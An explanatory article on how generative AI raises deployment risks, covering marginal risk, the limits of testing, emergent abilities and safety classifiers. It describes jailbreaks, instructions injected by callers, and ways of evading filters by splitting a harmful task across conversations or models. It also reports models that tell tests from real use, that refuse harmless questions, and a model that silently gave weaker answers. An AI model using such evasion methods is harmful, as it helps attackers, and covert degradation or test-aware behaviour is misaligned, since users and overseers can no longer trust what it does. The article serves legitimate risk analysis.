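# How generative AI amplifies deployment risks: flexible models, manipulation by users and late safeguards

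## Generative models and the risks of putting AI into use

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples of products built on such models. Deployment risk is the chance that an AI system causes harm once it is in real use. The harm can come from customers using the system for tasks its makers never planned for, from people attacking it, or from faults that testing missed. Every AI system carries this risk. Generative models seem to increase it, though researchers and regulators disagree about how much, and much of the disagreement depends on what they compare the models with.

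### How a model arrives at an answer

A generative model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that during pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. A language model's task is to predict which piece of text comes next. The result is a base model, which has a broad store of information but has not yet been taught how to behave. Developers then refine it in post-training by showing it sample answers, rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest. Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, happens mostly in this phase.

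The text a user types is the prompt. The company that runs the product usually places a system prompt before it, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see, such as "keep to questions about this airline" or "never give medical advice". Software joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new prompt into one text for the model. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explains that language models work from probabilities for what might come next in a given context. The software picks a continuation, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

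A system prompt influences a model's answer but does not strictly bind it, because the model receives the prompt as more text. Similarly, safety training makes a refusal very likely when a request resembles the ones developers trained on, but does not guarantee it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent.

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from causing harm, and many safeguards are outside the model itself. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, web access and content processing. One common addition is a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

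How much of this protection remains depends on how people access the model. When they use a company's service, their requests go to computers the company controls, so the company can screen inputs and outputs, keep records, suspend accounts or swap in a corrected model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained weights, alter them and run the model on their own computer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer by default sees nothing of this use ("foundation model" is a common name for a large model that others adapt to their own purposes).

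### The risks that came before

Older, predictive AI systems, which sort or score things, still dominate industrial applications, according to the OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policy. A spam filter, for example, reads an email and returns one of two labels.

A spam filter can fail in several ways after release. An office manager might use it to screen job applications, which is outside its intended purpose, and lose good candidates because it was trained on advertising and fraud. Spammers send hostile inputs, misspelling telltale words or putting the message in a picture. Mail also changes, so a filter with excellent results on last year's messages can miss a kind of fraud that didn't exist when its makers tested it. If monitoring is weak and no one opens the junk folder, missing invoices can pile up there for months. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence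 Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the last two problems in general terms: data can change "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", and the complexity of AI systems makes failures hard to detect and respond to.

The damage is limited, however. A spammer who gets past the filter gets an email delivered, but he cannot make the filter write the email, translate it into forty languages or draft the fake invoice that goes with it. NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks on machine learning reflects this difference between predictive and generative systems. It covers evasion (inputs that fool the system), poisoning (corrupted training data) and privacy attacks (extracting information the system should not reveal) for both, and adds misuse for generative systems. Misuse here means deliberately using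 a model to harm others or break the law, which is only possible if the model's output is useful.

A general-purpose model also changes the older problems because it can do many tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. The phrase "outside the intended purpose" therefore loses much of its meaning.

### Counting successful misuse

A simple multiplication helps to keep the routes to harm apart:

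**successful misuses = people who try × attempts per person per day × chance that an attempt succeeds × days until the fix**

The formula is this reference's own and is meant for bookkeeping, not forecasting. Suppose 1,000 people try a harmful request twice a day, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and the developer takes ten days to close the gap. Then 1,000 × 2 × 1% × 10 = 200 attempts succeed in that time. Doubling every factor gives 2,000 × 4 × 2% × 20 = 3,200, sixteen times the original total, though each change is modest and wouldn't look alarming in isolation. Defenders benefit from the same multiplication, since cutting any one factor to a tenth reduces the original 200 to 20.

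The last factor is the mitigation lag, the time between a risk reaching users and a working safeguard being in place. If some copies of a model never receive a fix, the lag for those copies keeps growing.

The formula counts successes, not the people who succeed. In the first case, each person makes 20 attempts with a 1% chance of success each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In the doubled case, each person makes 80 attempts at 2%, and the chance rises to about 80%. For abusive messages, the total number of successes is probably the more useful measure. For a harm that requires only one success, the share of people who eventually succeed is more useful, and persistence alone can bring that share close to 100%.

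Severity is another multiplier of risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the agency's profile for generative AI, defines risk by combining an event's likelihood with the severity of its consequences. Three thousand insulting poems may do less harm than one working piece of malicious software, a difference the formula cannot capture unless it includes severity.

The factors also affect one another. When somebody posts a jailbreak online, the success rate rises, people who could never have found it themselves start using it, and those already trying have reason to try more often. The post may also alert the developer and lead to a faster fix. A change in one factor can therefore more than double the total, or be partly offset by its effects on the other factors.

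Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) published a similar calculation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiplied the number of attackers, attacks per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage from each success. For nine cyberattack scenarios, they first estimated these factors with little or no AI, using threat data and past cases. They then estimated how much AI would shift each factor, given AI systems' scores on two tests of hacking skill. Nine security experts supplied those second estimates for one scenario. For all nine scenarios, the team used language models prompted to act as experts, whose estimates were often lower than the humans'.

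With the AI systems of 2025, expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, in different proportions, and none was the main driver. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which is fair given how they obtained them. But the pattern is evidence against explaining AI misuse only by how often attacks succeed, without considering how many people are attacking.

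### Whether any of this is new

Generative AI "can exacerbate existing AI risks, and creates unique risks", according to NIST's July 2024 profile. The profile lists twelve risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it. They include confabulation (false content that a model presents with confidence), easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, and easier production of abusive images. According to the profile, many of the risks come from what people do with the models, including "unsafe repurposing" with no hostile intent.

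EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) had reached the agency the month before, in response to a draft. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, asked NIST to treat the dangers of generative AI as extensions of older ones, "not as qualitatively different risks requiring entirely new forms of risk mitigation". It argued that impact assessments, regular accuracy testing and red-teaming (having people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) would still work. EPIC also worried that a separate list of generative risks could turn into a parallel rulebook, confuse the companies meant to follow it and weaken protections already in the general framework. It proposed merging some entries, such as confabulation and deliberate disinformation, arguing that a false statement does the same damage whoever or whatever is at fault. NIST kept those two separate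 in its final list.

The two positions are closer than they sound. EPIC welcomed the detailed descriptions and itself referred to the "unique" risks of generative AI, which it wanted companies to manage alongside the general ones. NIST issued the profile as a companion to the general framework. Six of the profile's twelve entries define the risk as something that has become easier, with phrases such as "eased production" and "lowered barriers", which describe differences of degree. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) also find mostly differences of degree between generative AI and what came before: it is more accessible to ordinary users, more expensive to build, faster in its development and likely to have a larger economic effect.

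Whether familiar remedies are enough for generative models remains in dispute. EPIC is persuasive that they are the right kind of remedy. Red-teaming a chatbot is recognisably the same activity as red-teaming a fraud detector. But other remedies may fall well short, because an impact assessment starts from a list of uses and an accuracy test needs a right answer to check against. A generative model will attempt almost any request, so its uses don't fit on a short list, and very often there is no single right answer.

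### Marginal risk

If the risks of generative AI are new largely in degree, the relevant measure is how much risk it adds. Kapoor and colleagues named this marginal risk and defined it for open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. More broadly, it is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The claim that generative AI amplifies risk can only be supported by such a comparison. Suppose that 150 of the 200 successful misuses in the sum above would have happened anyway with a search engine and an image editor. The model then accounts for only the other 50.

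Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for finding the difference. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, establishes how much of the harm already occurs, and records the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the models add, asks how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

They worked through two cases. In the first, people alter photographs to make sexual images of someone without consent. This long predates generative AI. Photoshop served the purpose for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already turned out more than 100,000 such images of women using simpler techniques. Open-weight image models still added a great deal, because users could tune them to depict a particular person, people without any skill could then operate the result, and the models ran on an ordinary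 laptop. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences poor. (Closed services offer no guarantee either, as the sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok in early 2026 demonstrated.)

The second case was the automated search for security holes in software. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new models as well, and they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model. That rating now looks out of date. Bengio and colleagues report a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

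Assessments of biological risk have shifted in the same way. NIST's profile cited studies in which language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine provides. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A finding of low marginal risk should therefore include its date.

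Such findings are also scarcer than the debate suggests. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six could not show any added risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Meanwhile, capabilities are advancing faster than the evidence about them, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

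Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps do not include weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The steps also cannot cover a danger nobody has thought of. Because percentages can mislead, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

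Choosing a baseline is the harder problem. One can compare a new model with a world that has no generative AI, with its developer's previous model, or with what competitors already offer, and the answers may differ enormously. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the comparison with competitors. It holds that if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, the risk added by a release "is likely low". That may well be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already identified this danger.

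When each release is compared only with the one before, total risk can climb while every comparison looks harmless, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens to the proverbial boiling frog. Ten releases that each raise risk by 5% over the previous one raise it by 63% in total. Judging whether generative models as a class amplify deployment risks therefore requires a fixed baseline of the tools people had before these models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows one way to do this. It first estimates each scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then calculates what the models add.

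## Why a model that can do almost anything cannot be fully tested

Estimating how much a model adds to a risk requires knowing what the model can do. Developers learn this mainly by testing, and their testing methods come from single-purpose products.

### What an ordinary product test relies on

The makers of a spam filter can test it thoroughly because it has a single, known purpose. They collect messages like those it will process, keep some out of training, and count how often the filter mislabels those. If it lets through 2% of spam and blocks 0.1% of genuine mail, a customer can decide whether that is good enough. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, people can rely on such a count in real use only if the test has enough cases to separate a real difference from luck, the cases resemble those in deployment, and success carries over to cases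 outside the test.

A general-purpose model makes every step of testing harder. Its purpose is something like "be helpful", and no tester can derive a list of test cases from that. Its inputs are whatever people type. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, point out that people can phrase the same task in very different ways and get answers of varying quality. Errors are also harder to count. Two good summaries of a phone call may not share a sentence, so somebody has to judge each one for completeness, accuracy and fluency. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that relying on human judges alone can be prohibitively expensive. Scoring can instead be automated, sometimes with another language model, but people then have to check the scorer.

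### The size of the input space

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of 20 tokens (about fifteen English words), far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain. A machine running a billion tests a second would need about 3,000 years to test them all. Real prompts can also run to many pages, include pictures and follow on from a long conversation. And because software usually picks each token with some randomness, a model that answers a prompt well once may answer the same prompt badly the next time.

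Testers therefore try a random sample of requests. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random requests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* random tests without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For a million tests without a failure, this upper limit is 3 in a million.

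That would be excellent for most products but may not be for a widely used model, because the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) explains. At a billion requests a day, a limit of 3 in a million still allows 3,000 failures daily. The true figure could be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the limit to three failures a day would take a billion clean tests, as many as a full day's traffic, and a person or a program would have to judge every answer.

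Actual test sets are far smaller than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 requests. By the rule of three, a model that refused all of them could still comply with almost 0.6% of similar requests.

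Kaur uses simple probability to argue that such tests still have value. If a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model causes harm on 1 in 100 requests of some kind or on 1 in 200, then 458 random requests without harm cut the odds of the higher rate to about a tenth of what they were. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a run of 520 requests without harm lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Kaur calculates that with a ceiling of 100,000 requests, no clean result can even halve the odds once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has established whether help with weapons of mass destruction is that rare, but if it is, larger benchmarks are the wrong thing to ask for.

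### Why random tests miss what a determined user looks for

The rule of three holds only if users send the same mix of requests as the testers. This condition can fail even when no user is hostile. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which undermines the assumption that a model behaves the same way in both.

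A person who wants the model to fail deliberately sends a different mix of requests from the one used in testing. Suppose one request in a billion produces a dangerous answer. A random sample of a million requests has about a 0.1% chance of including one. But someone with a rough idea of the model's weak spots might find one in an evening by varying the wording and building on partial successes. They can then send that request repeatedly or post it for others to use. The failure rate among those requests may approach 100%, even if the model passed a million random tests. Jailbreak testing tries to imitate this search.

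Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy. A request that a model refuses almost every time may still succeed once in many tries. They call its chance of success the elicitation probability, and most of the risk often comes from the few requests where it is highest. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and find that the top scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. A developer can fit that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of users.

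The team tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of trials, the method underestimated the risk from the worst request 34% of the time, which would make a model look safer than it is. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt, so it accounts for a large number of users much better than for users who invent new attacks.

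Skilled attackers can help testers match the ingenuity of users. Kaur illustrates this with invented percentages, in which an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the harm occurs once in 1,000 ordinary benchmark prompts, one failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 of those prompts that produce no harm. In practice, nobody knows how often a team's attacks would have worked on an unsafe version of the same model, so a failed attack is hard to interpret.

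### Abilities that come to light after release

Testers also need to know which abilities to look for, and Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described why this is difficult in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. As developers increase a model's data, computing power and parameters (its weights), its average error in predicting text falls so smoothly that they can plan investments around it. But particular skills can improve abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day.

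Researchers have since disputed how sudden such jumps are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that the jumps may come from how answers are scored. If a sum has a four-digit answer and a model's chance of getting each digit right climbs steadily from 50% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 6% to 81%. The model improves gradually, but a test that accepts only complete answers makes the improvement look abrupt. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) supports this view. With results from many more models, several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the researchers could often forecast the steep part from models that were barely better than chance.

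Other findings suggest that a model's skills can be hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models of the same size that started training with different random weights. A skill such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different points in training, and never appeared in some of the smallest models. Larger models acquired it earlier and more reliably. All the models were very small, with at most 410 million parameters, so the result may not apply to current ones.

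The later work qualifies the 2022 account but does not overturn it. Developers can forecast some skills from weaker models, but only if someone has thought to measure those skills.

Jumps of this kind happen between one model and the next, so experience with the old model is an incomplete guide to the new one. Discoveries after release usually happen for a simpler reason, which is that nobody had tried the right request before. Ganguli and colleagues were surprised to find that language models could increasingly work as simple recommendation systems as they grew, with very little data for that purpose. A harmful ability can go unnoticed in the same way until one of millions of users happens on it.

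People can also get better results from a model without changing its weights. Bengio and colleagues write that since January 2025, improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test of easy questions, shows how much extra computing power can help. Raising the setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the strictest measure of consistency from 35% to 68%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 8% to 45%.

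Tools have a similar effect. A model that miscounts the letters in a long word can write a short program to count them, once somebody connects it to software that runs code. Kelly and colleagues withheld web search and code execution to test the model alone. That is a sensible way to study a model, but the results do not transfer to a product with those tools, and other companies may connect them long after the developer has finished testing.

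### Why developers cannot read the answer off the inside

An engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear from its materials and design, without driving every possible lorry over it. AI developers cannot do the same for a model, even though they can inspect every weight.

Bengio and colleagues explain that a model spreads what it has learned across its neurons, so researchers often cannot isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour or trace how an input led to an output. Methods for interpreting models' internals require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

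Baherwani and colleagues compared saved copies of a model from just before and just after it acquired a skill, and identified up to sixteen attention heads involved in the skill. These components determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Imposing the later attention patterns on the earlier copy recovered most of the skill, which is good evidence of how it works. But the researchers began with a chosen task and its correct answer, then looked for the parts involved. A developer deciding whether to release a model most needs a list of the skills nobody has thought of, and this procedure does not produce one.

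### What Humanity's First Exam found

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built their exam from questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They started with 321 questions. At least one of five models available in spring 2026 had got each question wrong at least once in four tries. The team then wrote variants with the same logic but different names, wording or layout, and dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people could solve or that proved ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable. That left 136 questions, each with three variants, or 544 prompts in total.

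The study ran 18 models six times on every prompt. The usual score is the chance of a correct answer on a single try, and the five best models scored 96% to 98%. The strict score is the chance that a model answers all four versions of a question correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this score, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Each of the five could solve at least one version of every question, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. Modest differences between models on the usual score also became large on the strict one. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the usual score and 29.4 behind on the strict one, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

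Testers can learn more from how the errors are distributed than from the averages. If errors fell at random, a model with a 97% chance of success per try would get sixteen out of sixteen only 61% of the time. The best models did far better than that because their errors cluster on certain prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs.

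Failures are surprisingly often confined to a single version of a question. Among the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the question families with any failure had failures in only one of their four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which produced 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three versions produced 11 failures in total. A tester who had written only one of those three would probably have marked the skill as passed and stopped testing it.

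A model can therefore have an excellent average score and still consistently fail on a request that closely resembles ones it handles perfectly. Human intuition is a poor guide to which requests those are. Across question types, models tended to be less accurate where people were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models did badly at counting objects in pictures. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text problems.

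The 86% is not an estimate of how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong. The exam also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Individual human testers were right 91% of the time on the 136 questions in their original wording, less often than the best models, and the team did not test people on repeated tries or on the variants. The prompts came from a search for failures, but nobody was adjusting them to defeat the particular model under test. Worst-case performance would presumably be lower against someone who was.

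### Narrowing a model to one task

A bank might reply that it wants a model for only one job, such as summarising customers' complaint calls, and that it can test that job without testing everything else.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe how this works, following 2011 guidance on model risk from US bank regulators. The bank writes down the intended use and rates its risk, based on how much the business will rely on the output and how serious errors would be. The developers test the model, then a separate validation team tests it again. For summaries, the validators look for missing points and invented facts. They introduce synonyms or misspellings to see whether the result changes, and group the calls to find the kinds the model handles badly. Before launch, the bank can lock the software to the approved task, restrict who uses it, screen inputs and outputs, and require trained staff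 to review each summary before anyone acts on it. The bank monitors the model for as long as it is in use.

This gives the bank much of what the spam filter's makers had. The purpose is written down, new calls mostly resemble old ones, and reviewers can agree on what counts as an error. The rule of three also becomes useful. If reviewers find no invented figure in 3,000 randomly chosen summaries, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A bank with 10,000 complaint calls a month could expect no more than about ten such errors, and staff would have a reasonable chance of catching them. The bank is largely right when the task is closed and users mean well.

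Its case is weaker if the lock consists only of training or instructions. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 to fantasy role-playing. Players could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs, which in effect gave them back-door access to the whole of GPT-3. A system prompt that tells a chatbot to discuss only airline bookings is the same kind of lock. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge the problem by listing use beyond the approved purpose among the heightened risks of general models. Even a call summariser without a chat window takes in text from outsiders, because a caller can say anything, including an instruction meant for the software.

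Limits enforced outside the model are more reliable. If the bank only needs each complaint sorted into one of twelve categories, the surrounding program can discard any other output. A caller who manipulates the model can then cause nothing worse than a wrong category. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish such bounded outputs from newly written text. They also advise validators to ask whether a simpler method would do, such as copying out the important sentences of a call instead of composing a summary. Both approaches give up much of what made a generative model attractive to the bank. A chatbot that has to answer open questions in its own words cannot be restricted to fixed categories or copied sentences, so its operator has to rely more on safety classifiers, which also make errors.

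The bank's approval also applies to only one version of one system. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call for new tests whenever the model, its data sources or its technical environment changes. Banks often use models from outside vendors, who may change them on their own schedule. A vendor that sells the same model to the general public cannot limit it to complaint calls. Other customers will use it for their own tasks, and the vendor can learn very little from the bank's results about how the model will perform on them.

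## Why harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones

A company that sells one model to everybody often has only the text of a request to go on when deciding whether the model should answer it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", where vulnerabilities are flaws that an attacker can use to get into a system or misuse it. A programmer might type this to fix the flaws before anyone else notices them, but someone who has stolen another company's code might type the same words, and no classifier can determine from the word "my" who owns the code.

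Finding vulnerabilities is dual use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and so are many activities in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. (Anthropic is the company behind Claude, and Claude Fable 5 is a model it released in June 2026.) Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A user can add an explanation, such as "I work in a vaccine laboratory", but someone with harmful aims can falsely give the same explanation.

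### Four categories of cybersecurity request

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a short withdrawal, Anthropic published a list, in four categories, of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Plain example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Block everything |
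| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's network to test its defences | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning for computers that anyone can reach over the internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw in a program | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The prohibited category covers requests that help attackers far more than defenders, or that could cause very serious harm. Anthropic blocks these requests even though it acknowledges that security teams regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as getting past detection software.

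Requests that could serve either a legitimate or a criminal purpose are the hardest to handle. For example, companies pay specialists to break into their systems, a service known as penetration testing, and the specialists do much of what a criminal would do. Anthropic writes that context separates the two cases: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A request for help getting past a login page doesn't show either of these.

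A request to find vulnerabilities is low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaws, and high-risk if they could not. This applies the idea of marginal risk to single requests, so a request can change category when a competitor releases a better model. The distinction is also hard for a classifier to make, because nobody may know how well hidden a flaw is until the model has found it.

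### The safety margin and its price

Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, so a developer can move the boundary well into the range of harmless requests. The classifier then blocks a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to pass, and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the effect of minor jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary can get only probably harmless requests through.

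Safeguards against harmful requests also block legitimate ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged the filters "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other leading model. The system passes blocked questions to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. Users whose questions are wrongly blocked therefore still get an answer, but not from the better model they are paying for.

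Telling users when a safeguard has intervened matters because a researcher who doesn't know may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. At first, Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that the backlash made Anthropic switch within days to telling users openly.

Anthropic has since narrowed both margins. In August 2026 an update cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1, released in September, interrupts programmers on cybersecurity grounds about 60% less often per session than Fable 5. Part of that drop comes from a policy change, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities and Fable 5 mostly was not. Allowing a type of request reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier is no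 better at recognising intentions. Both percentages count interruptions, so they do not measure how many harmful requests get through.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and misses one, but it also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Just under 1% of the 10,098 requests it blocks are harmful.

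The classifier isn't a bad one. Harmful requests are simply so rare in this example that a small error rate on the harmless majority produces far more alarms than the harmful requests do. If *b* is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then:

**share of alarms that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))**

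For half the requests it flags to be harmful, the classifier would have to flag only about one harmless request in 10,000 while still catching 99% of the harmful ones.

A developer can also move the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the classifier blocks a request. The table uses the same million requests. Its second row repeats the example above, and the error rates in the other rows are invented to show the usual pattern.

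| Share of harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 of 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 99 of 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 80 of 100 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 50 of 100 | 100 | 33% |

Catching each additional harmful request means blocking more harmless ones than catching the previous one did. Increasing the number caught from 50 to 80 blocks another 30 harmless requests per extra catch. Going from 80 to 99 blocks about 470 per extra catch, and catching the last harmful request blocks almost 40,000.

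Whether that trade-off is justified depends on the severity of the harm. If a missed request does 1,000 times as much damage as a wrongly blocked one, the developer should choose the second row, because 470 is below 1,000 and 40,000 is far above it. If the request could contribute to an epidemic, wrongly blocking 40,000 biology students may well be justified. Anthropic reasoned this way when it chose its broad biology filter, and added that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

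Better training can improve all the rows at once. A second classifier could check the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, both would flag 98 of the harmful requests and only 100 of the harmless ones, so about half the alarms would be correct. But two classifiers that read the same ambiguous sentence will often make the same mistake. If a thousand honest programmers and one attacker send identical words, a filter that checks only the words must block all 1,001 requests or none.

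### Dividing a harmful project into harmless parts

Attackers can disguise a harmful request by asking only for things that honest people also ask for. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe how a user might request the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. Each part has ordinary uses, and a filter that examines one conversation at a time has no access to the others. The user must know which parts to request and how they fit together, so the method is less useful to a complete beginner, but Glukhov and colleagues note that a model might supply that information too.

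A user can also split a harmful task between different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker open-weight model that rarely refused but often could not complete the task alone. They gave the capable model only the difficult, harmless part of each task and used the weaker model for the rest.

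In one test, models had to write working programs that contained a particular security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. To test whether dividing the task was enough, the researchers also gave both parts to Llama 2 70B, which succeeded only about 3% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the two models. Every request Opus received was harmless, so its safeguards never failed.

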